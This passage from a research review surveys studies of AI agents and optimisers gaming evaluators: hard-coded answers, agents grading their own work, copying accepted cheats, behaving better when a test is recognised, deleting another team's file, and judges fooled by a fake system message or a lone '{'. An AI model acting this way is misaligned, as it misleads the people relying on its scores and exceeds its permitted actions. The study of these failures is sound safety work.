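The same group had earlier studied loops that make existing code faster, using three models and 100 steps per run. In 43 tasks, agents rewrote small routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the routine's speed by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. In 73.8 per cent of the optimisations, the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. The share of tasks with visible gains exceeded the share with real gains by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

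These figures also include some genuine improvements, because Zhao and colleagues counted any result at or below the original training speed as hacking. If a routine takes up 1 per cent of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only half a per cent, which ordinary timing noise can easily hide. Ten further tasks, on scheduling and packing problems, avoid this difficulty because the hidden score used more cases of the same problems. The hacking rate on those tasks was 46.8 per cent.

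In one variant, the model was asked to review its own search for signs of gaming whenever the visible score reached a new high. This lowered the rate of gaming from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics routines but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on the other ten tasks.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a real product to show in more detail what agents do late in a search. The team runs an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The app needs a program that takes an error-filled transcript of a recording, works out which verses the person recited, splits the transcript by verse, and rejects recordings that aren't recitation. The program's score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2. Claude Code and Codex each ran an autoresearch loop three times from the same instructions, with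 a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

In the first study, the loop scored every version on all 258 recordings, and its failure report printed the correct verses for each miss. All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. The three Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with scores between 0.062 and 0.088. The Codex runs were only modestly ahead at that stage, at 0.026 to 0.044, but they continued and finished with an average of 0.007.

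Much of this later gain came from special-casing. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its verse. A few such numbers can be legitimate, for example to mark where a chapter begins, but counting them was easy and required no judgement about the agent's intentions. The instructions didn't forbid special-casing.

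### Gains that survive on new data

For their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and changed four things. They kept 107 of the recordings hidden, stopped printing the correct verses, told both agents that a hidden set existed, and gave each run its own copy of the files. They made the last change after a Codex run read another agent's unfinished work through a shared version history. They discarded and repeated the affected runs.

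No final program in the second study contained a stored verse number. The study made all four changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered, but an agent has much less to memorise if failure reports never show it the correct answers.

| Average of three runs (lower is better) | Visible recordings | Hidden recordings | Hidden, without the rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
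| Codex | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.085 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues predicted that Codex would lose more on the hidden recordings, and its average loss was 4.5 times Claude's. Nearly all of the difference comes from one Codex run's mistake on one recording. The hidden set contains only two recordings that aren't recitation, so a single mistake on them adds 0.5 to the score. Without the component for these two recordings, Codex lost about 0.065 and Claude 0.052, and Codex's programs were better on new data.

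Codex's extra experiments therefore seem to have been wasted rather than harmful, unlike those that produced the lookup-table compiler. This is probably because the late changes to the Quran program kept the general algorithm, while the lookup table replaced the compiler. If so, a company should worry more about a late jump in score that comes with a complete rewrite than about a series of small special cases.

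The best program, which now runs in the app, scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings. The hand-built system it replaced scored 0.760, and Askarbekuly and colleagues describe the change as a tenfold improvement. The old system misjudged one of the two non-recitation recordings, and without that component of the score the comparison is 0.079 to 0.26, or about threefold. The team chose the best program by its hidden score, so selection slightly inflates that score.

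*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether gains carry over when the loop improves an agent instead of a program. An optimiser edits the instructions, tools and code around a fixed language model, GPT-5.5. The tasks came from the hardest level of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs that software can check automatically. The optimiser GEPA rewrites the agent's instructions, and Meta Harness edits its code. RELAI-VCL can change either but rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. Wang and colleagues work at RELAI, which makes RELAI-VCL.

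Each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones, gave each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22, and tested again. Every test allowed two attempts per task. They report pass rates for the 12 tasks and for all 22, so readers can work out the results on the new tasks by subtraction.

| Successful attempts | 12 tuned tasks (of 24) | 10 new tasks (of 20) | All 22 tasks after the second round (of 44) |
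|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

Before the second round, GEPA's agent scored 54.5 per cent on the 22 tasks, against 56.8 per cent for the original agent, and Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted. The difference is one attempt in 44. On the new tasks alone it is three attempts in 20, which could still easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also say that RELAI-VCL transferred best, but its lead on the 22 tasks comes from the 12 it had already been optimised on, and Meta Harness did slightly better on the new ones.

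The text of GEPA's instructions is much stronger evidence of overfitting than the scores. The instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. Most of the additions were lessons listed under the names of particular tasks, and some details appeared to come straight from the tasks. Meta Harness and RELAI-VCL made general edits, such as better handling of badly formed commands or a check before the agent declares a job finished. The experiment is too small to show that RELAI-VCL's rule against breaking solved tasks, though sensible, caused its lead.

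### Open-ended tasks invite more exploits

An agent that optimises a sorting program has little control over how the evaluator works, but a research agent may choose the data, design the evaluation and write up the result. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, measured how often agents exploit an evaluation when their instructions neither encourage nor forbid it. They gave 17 language models one session on each of 38 tasks, with a target score the agent had to reach. During a session, the agent could run the visible scorer repeatedly and revise its work between runs. An evaluator then read the full record of each session, helped by automatic checks for actions such as opening a file of test answers.

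The agents exploited the evaluation in 30.5 per cent of sessions on open-ended research tasks and in 2.9 per cent of sessions on specific programs. There were 105 cases in all, and each model exploited the evaluation on at least three tasks. On a task about certifying a model, every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and then graded itself. On another task, agents trained a text classifier on the test answers.

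The tenfold difference makes sense if exploits depend mostly on what the agent can access. Huang and colleagues found that task type explained much more of the variation than model choice. But the two groups of tasks also differ in subject and in how loose their scoring is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's control over the evaluation.

The 2.9 per cent is also far below the 73.8 per cent that Zhao and colleagues found for graphics routines. The two studies used different tasks and models, and they also counted different things. Huang and colleagues looked for exploits in the agent's actions, while Zhao and colleagues counted every visible gain that failed to appear in the hidden score. The gap fits the explanation that most such failures in code optimisation involve no deliberate cheating.

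In the 51 sessions where Huang and colleagues could identify when exploitation began, the median starting point was 71 per cent of the way through. Agents may turn to exploits after honest attempts fail. The late start could also arise because an agent can submit its work as soon as an exploit succeeds, which would put the exploit near the end of the session. In later settings, they studied how agents behave when they are allowed to exploit the evaluation and how well reviewers notice.

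### When agents can see earlier submissions

In an evolutionary loop, the model works from earlier high-scoring programs, so one exploit among them can lead to many more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how strongly such examples influence an agent. Its 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work.

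The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. If a program passed the faulty test, the agent had therefore very likely cheated. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round. Programs that passed the visible tests were automatically labelled as accepted in the record. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Another experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence,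 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without the sentence. Many search loops give their agents this kind of information.

Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In live teams, a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its teammates to cheat too, so part of that difference may come from the problems. Experiments that planted the cheat avoid this. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

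Whether agents copied a cheat depended partly on whether the record showed it as accepted. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission and that the code also shows agents a method. Both seem to contribute, since agents copied the same cheat less often when it was rejected, but some still copied it.

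Giving an exploit a score of zero may therefore not be enough in a search loop if later agents can still read it. Some loops keep failed attempts in the prompt so that the model can learn from them. Removing exploits from the archive seems safer, although Vaid leaves that for future experiments. Deleting exact copies won't help much, because in the one experiment where Vaid checked this, every agent that cheated had written its own code.

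Two results suggest that the effect has limits. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. Starting a new conversation for each candidate may therefore help, provided the old code isn't carried over. Warnings also worked if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent still copied one recorded as accepted.

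Vaid's problems have no honest solution that passes, so the 94 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary search loops. A company's sorting program, for example, can usually be made faster, so an honest candidate can compete with an exploit. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

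### Rates for the newest models

The most recent comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The test covers more than exploits of an evaluator. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

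The tracker's front page gives the rates for the newest OpenAI and Google models. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the same results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
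| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models do far better here than reports from earlier in the year suggest. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026, all five frontier models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

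A cheating rate from one set of scenarios is a poor guide to the rate on another, though. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's cases, in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, and in about 30 per cent of runs on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). That benchmark contains planted loopholes, as does *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) built from ordinary command-line tasks.

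Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. On an ordinary benchmark task with a flawed scorer, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw. The results come from a few days' work and peralice calls them very tentative, but they are a reason not to assume that a low rate on a safety test will hold in a company's own loop.

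Even a rate that holds can be too high for a long search. If an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a loop of 100 attempts has a 55 per cent chance of including at least one cheat. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent. Real rates vary by task, so many loops will be safer than this and some much less safe. The average rate per attempt matters less to the company than whether an exploit, once it appears, scores higher than the honest candidates.

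## Experiments: model judges and learned scorers as the evaluator

A test suite can check whether a list is in order, but not whether an explanation is clear. A company that wants clearer explanations will probably use a learned scorer, which has learned from examples what to reward. The scorer may be a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

Programs and learned scorers make different mistakes. A program applies the same rule to every candidate, so it goes wrong on cases its author did not foresee. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers often rejected correct answers, especially those written by stronger models. Model-based checkers were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training.

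A learned scorer is most accurate on candidates that resemble its training examples. For other candidates it has to extrapolate, and its errors tend to grow. Suppose its examples show 300-word explanations beating 100-word ones but include none of 3,000 words. The scorer may rate a 3,000-word explanation higher still, whether or not it is better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a model towards such outputs, which were rare in the scorer's training data.

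### A large scorer in place of people

Measuring this effect takes a very large number of human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" scorer, as the target. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used these comparisons to train and check smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

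They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The gold score first rose and then fell under both, and two formulas fitted the curves:

R_best-of-n(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for 10 candidates, 1.9 for 100 and 3.2 for 60,000. The coefficient α describes how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and β describes how quickly the gains fade. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they then tested it on searches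 of up to 60,000.

The best-of-n gain peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 100 candidates, a search of 1,000 keeps 92 per cent of the best gain, a search of 60,000 keeps 56 per cent, and a search of about 5 million keeps none. The decline is much gentler than in the invented pool with the doctored clocks, where the candidate selected from 1,000 was already worthless. A smooth curve like this suits a scorer with many modest errors, but probably not one with a rare exploit that outscores every other candidate.

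Independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because under the regression formula a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation beyond the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

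A synthetic gold scorer can show how far a proxy trained on its labels departs from it under optimization pressure, but not whether the gold scorer itself is right. If the gold scorer overrates long answers, the proxy learns the same preference, and both scores can rise while people find the answers worse. Gao and colleagues call this gap between the gold scorer's labels and human intent the main limitation of their work.

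### What later experiments changed

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still uses this design, with best-of-n searches over up to 405 candidates and three kinds of reward model. The standard reward model scored its own selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold scorer rated the standard model's selections the lowest.

Gao's experiments left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. They assume that the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that the proxy learns from M comparisons, and that the optimised model stays within a KL divergence of K from the original. If every answer suits every prompt, the gain is at most

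σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and even a perfect proxy can only pick the best of them. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit on the proxy's performance by only 37 per cent.

The experiment used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and searches of up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain in gold score closely followed √(log M). But for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for √(log M)), so the data support slow growth more firmly than this exact formula.

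Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether a more accurate judge is also safer to optimise. They trained model judges to compare short stories, then trained story-writing models against those judges. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold scorer more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the models trained against the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold score. An earlier version of one judge, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, also produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3 per cent. The reasoning and verdict-only judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them.

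The result is harder to interpret because the gold scorer was also a verdict-only model, trained on Reddit votes, and may share preferences with judges of the same kind. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the verdict-only side's highest-rated writer began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two sides, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

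Tasks with known answers let researchers measure accuracy directly, without relying on a gold scorer that may itself be wrong. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran best-of-n searches of up to 48 candidates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The reward model's score kept rising as accuracy fell. The model writing the answers never changed, so the drop in accuracy came from selection alone.

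### Forecasting which flaw a model will exploit

Some model judges mark a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether measuring a judge can predict which of its flaws a model will exploit in training. Their study is the most direct test of this question because they recorded their forecasts before training began.

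They started from 14 kinds of worthless answer that earlier research had found. These include random characters, the single word "True" and a fake system message that tells the judge to approve everything. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Submit a fixed example of each kind as the answer to 471 problems, and record how often the judge accepts it.
2. Sample 4,000 answers from the model before training, and record how often it writes each kind.
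3. Multiply the two rates by 256, the number of answers in each training step. The result, called *exposure*, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The kind with the highest exposure is the forecast.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

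The 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely wrote such answers on its own, doing so in only 19 of 174,760 samples. The researchers therefore added all 14 kinds to its fine-tuning data, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent, and rotated these percentages across three versions of the model.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 runs with these models, and exposure correctly identified the first flaw exploited in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6, and the model's writing rate alone in 2. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would be exploited. The judge that scored 97.9 per cent on ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one that scored 93.3 per cent was exploited in only one of three.

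The 12 runs came from only three starting models, and worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. Six further runs are therefore more convincing. Each added only two kinds of worthless answer, totalling 3 to 3.8 per cent of the data. The researchers chose the two kinds so that one of the two rates would point to the wrong flaw. Exposure pointed to the right flaw in all six runs. The table shows one of the two runs in each setting.

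| Judge | Worthless answer | Model writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to have used advanced algorithms | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | yes |
| | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | yes |
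| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

In four other runs, a rule blocked one kind of worthless answer, as a company might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted exploit 30 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for all the model's answers. GRPO reinforces only above-average answers, so it could barely favour that exploit.

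In the two runs where the researchers blocked the winning exploit, another exploit took over only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

The forecast covers only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the first exploit had the lower acceptance rate, the other one had replaced it by the end of training. Once a model writes mostly one exploit, the average reward is high, so only an exploit that the judge accepts even more often can become more common. A company planning a long training run should therefore also worry about the flaws its judge accepts most often, even if the model rarely produces them at first.

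Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17 per cent of the time. When most of the eight answers in a group fail, training reinforces an accepted exploit more strongly because it outscores them, about 2.6 times as strongly as it would on easy problems.

This is close to the kind of forecast that validity theory requires, and the results support it for known flaws in one small model over 300 training steps. Some of these flaws are disappearing. Qwen3.6-35B, a judge from 2026, accepted "{" on 85 per cent of problems, but the newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the examples on at most 1.5 per cent of problems.

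### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

Models can also learn during training to exploit a program that checks too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checking program tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing individual trains (train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on). Some answers embedded the list in something that looked like a rule.

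The researchers detected this by giving every train and car a new name, leaving the colours and other attributes unchanged, and running the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. The test would miss an answer that identifies each train by its particular combination of attributes, because that answer would pass both times.

| Model | Lists of names among 1,000 tasks |
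|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| OLMo 3 32B and 7B | 0 |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 |

Helff and colleagues attribute the lists of names to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The pattern is consistent with this, but two OLMo models trained that way never listed names. The researchers also had to guess how OpenAI's models were trained. More than nine-tenths of the lists came from the harder half of the tasks.

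Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one against the original checker and one against a checker that renamed the trains. With the original checker, the two scores separated after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each condition only once, but the result suggests that a simple change to an evaluator can remove the reward for an exploit before the model learns it.

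### Finding the loopholes in old laws

Legal rules, like evaluators, set measurable conditions that only partly express what the rule-makers wanted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used this similarity to test whether training finds flaws that people are known to have found. They took 32 real sets of rules with documented loopholes, such as airline ticket conditions and American drug-patent law, and removed the amendments that had closed those loopholes. They also built 20 environments with planted loopholes and rewrote these as 20 fictional ones.

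The model received the rules, a role and a scoring scheme, but was not told to look for loopholes. It wrote a plan, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated it into actions and scored the outcome. Whenever a loophole worked, the system wrote a patch and added it to the next prompt, so the model had to keep finding new loopholes.

After reinforcement learning, the model's plans had matched 61 per cent of the historical amendments, and 91 per cent of the loopholes it found matched at least one amendment. Gemini 3 Flash also did the matching and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. A broad plan can still get credit for many amendments, and one plan for buying airline tickets matched nine of the ten.

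"Rediscovered" may be too strong, because these loopholes are public and the model had probably read about many of them. The comparison with methods that don't change the model's weights supports this suspicion. All four methods had the same budget of attempts.

| Method | Historical amendments matched | Planted loopholes matched | Fictional loopholes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54% | 44% | 61% |
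| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Sampling from the untrained model matched 54 per cent of the historical amendments. Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights finds what other searches can't, but training was clearly ahead on only one of the three sets and did much worse than best-of-N on the fictional one. They suggest that continued exploration is more useful with real rules, because an environment with planted loopholes has little left to find after the main one.

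### What carries over from training to search

A search loop with a fixed model can exploit a learned scorer, as the exam results showed. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a reward model guided a language model's choice of words as it wrote. Stronger guidance raised the reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the alternative fell below 40 per cent. Capping the reward for each word reduced the damage. *COBALT* (2026) describes models exploiting noisy feedback while they revise their own code. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt optimiser learned to insert keywords that the judge rewarded.

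How similar training and search are depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues found that at equal proxy scores, best-of-n and reinforcement learning had roughly similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak. At equal KL divergence the two methods looked very different, because reinforcement learning took far more KL both to improve and to deteriorate. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be applied to the other. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows more generally that distance from the original model alone can't rank methods by their vulnerability.

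Aouad and colleagues found the same dependence on training data for best-of-n and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. But the idealised form only reweighted 8,192 answers that the original model had already written, whereas real training can lead a model to write answers it would practically never have produced before.

Training also reinforces exploits that the judge accepts. Suppose a yes-or-no judge accepts 22 per cent of a model's answers to a problem, and 1.3 per cent of all answers are accepted exploits, about the rate in the last setting of the exposure table. Best-of-N has to choose among accepted answers at random, so it returns an exploit about 6 per cent of the time, however large N is. Under GRPO, each rewarded exploit makes further exploits more likely, until they can fill most of the output. If the judge instead gave graded scores and rated the exploit highest,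 best-of-100 would return an exploit about 73 per cent of the time, because that is how often 100 candidates would include at least one.

An evolutionary loop falls somewhere in between. The model's weights stay fixed, but an exploit that enters the prompt can lead to others, as in Vaid's experiments.

None of these experiments tests exposure as a forecast for a loop with a fixed model, or fits Gao's formulas to an evolutionary search. Raychev and colleagues didn't test whether their less accurate judges would also work better for best-of-N. The exposure forecast would be the easiest of these to test, because it needs only a set of known bad answers, a judge and a few thousand samples. In an evolutionary loop, the company would have to take new samples as the prompt filled up with winners, because the rate measured at the start would soon be out of date.

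## Case reports: exploits found in working discovery systems

In the experiments covered so far, researchers were looking for exploits, but people who run search loops to find new mathematics or faster code come across them by accident. Their reports describe the flaws that a search found in evaluators built for real work, and what it took to repair them. The most detailed reports come from mathematicians using AlphaEvolve and from teams whose language models write programs for graphics processors.

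### A curve checked at six points

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. It also found loopholes in the evaluators, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". One example is a "leaky verifier", which checks only finitely many points for a condition that must hold at infinitely many, such as a function staying positive everywhere. Another is a setup that depends on unreliable answers from a cheap language model.

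An invented example shows how the leaky verifier fails. Suppose a search looks for the smallest c for which the curve x² − x + c never falls below zero between x = 0 and x = 1. The right answer is 0.25, because the curve is lowest at x = 0.5, where its height is c − 0.25. But the evaluator computes the height only at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The lowest height on that grid is c − 0.24, at 0.4 and 0.6, so c = 0.24 passes. The search appears to have improved on the true minimum, although its curve falls to −0.01 at x = 0.5.

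A finer grid makes this error very small: with 1,001 equal intervals, the false record would beat the true answer by only 0.00000025. But a finer grid helps much less if the search can also choose the shape of the curve. On the six-point grid, the search can subtract A·sin²(5πx), which is zero at every grid point and reaches A halfway between them. If the score rewards a small area under the curve, increasing A improves the score without limit, and the evaluator still finds nothing below zero. The same exploit works on a finer grid if the search uses a higher-frequency wave.

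To close the gap, the evaluator needs an argument that covers every point. Here algebra supplies one:

x² − x + c = (x − ½)² + (c − ¼)

A square is never negative, so the condition reduces to whether c is at least ¼, which a computer can check exactly with fractions. Where no such formula exists, the evaluator can use a limit on the slope instead. This curve is never steeper than 1, so between grid points it can drop by at most half the grid spacing. With 1,000 intervals, an evaluator that requires a height of at least 0.0005 at every grid point accepts c = 0.2505 and nothing lower. That value is slightly worse than the true answer but certainly valid. The evaluator has to recalculate the margin for each candidate, since a wavy curve has much steeper slopes.

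### Exact arithmetic for matrix multiplication

The same idea supports one of AlphaEvolve's best results. Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations, and nobody knows the smallest possible ω. The method taught in school gives 3. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177, a reduction about as large as most in the past 40 years.

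The researchers started from a 2025 theorem that three of them had proved with other colleagues. Under this theorem, any set of numbers that satisfies certain constraints gives an upper limit on ω. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that searches for such a set, which contains about 7 million numbers. Each version of the program ran for about five hours on one graphics processor and was scored by the limit it reached.

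A false record could have arisen in two ways. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding errors could make a constraint look satisfied when it narrowly fails. The constraints also contain a maximum over infinitely many probability distributions, and any finite set of trials could miss the highest value, just as checks at grid points can miss what a curve does between them.

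Dupont and colleagues prove a short lemma that bounds the maximum entropy. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a distribution is. Given one good trial distribution y and an error ε that a computer can calculate, the lemma shows that the true maximum lies between H(y) and H(y) + 2ε. They use the upper end of that range, which can only make the constraints harder to satisfy.

To deal with rounding errors, they convert the finished solution to fractions and recompute everything exactly. Logarithms are rarely fractions, so they replace each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, chosen so that the error makes the limit on ω slightly worse than it could be but cannot make it false.

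This check runs once, after the search, so the search itself can use fast, inexact arithmetic. Other search loops could do the same where a strict check is too slow to run on every candidate. The search may waste time on false leads, but the final check keeps them out of the published result.

AlphaEvolve produced only part of the improvement. About 0.000097 of the total 0.000162 came from an optimisation method that the team had designed before applying AlphaEvolve to it.

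### Testing some primes and proving the rest

Georgiev and colleagues also kept the score separate from the final check in their work on Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to build one from as few points as possible. In their version, coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime number p, like the hours on a clock. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for any p, and the score was the average size of the sets, suitably scaled, over many large primes.

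An average over chosen primes has the same weakness as the five stored lists, because a program can do well on those primes and badly on others. Something similar happened when the team asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published construction of a related kind of set. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the original by using "small heuristics that happen to work well for small primes".

In three dimensions, the team overcame the problem with two more AI systems. Deep Think derived a formula for the set's size and proved it. The mathematicians compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof then turned the argument into a formal proof that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. The resulting set has at most ¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛ points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The best earlier result had the same two leading terms but did not specify the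 rest.

The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The search produced all three constructions in the same way, but confirming them took very different amounts of human work.

### A ranking function that counted steps

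A shape defined by polynomial equations can have singular points, such as a place where a curve crosses itself. Geometers remove these points by repeating an operation called blowing up. To prove that this process ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns a value to the shape at each step. If the value keeps falling and cannot fall forever, the process must end. For one large class of number systems, nobody knows a suitable function in four or more dimensions.

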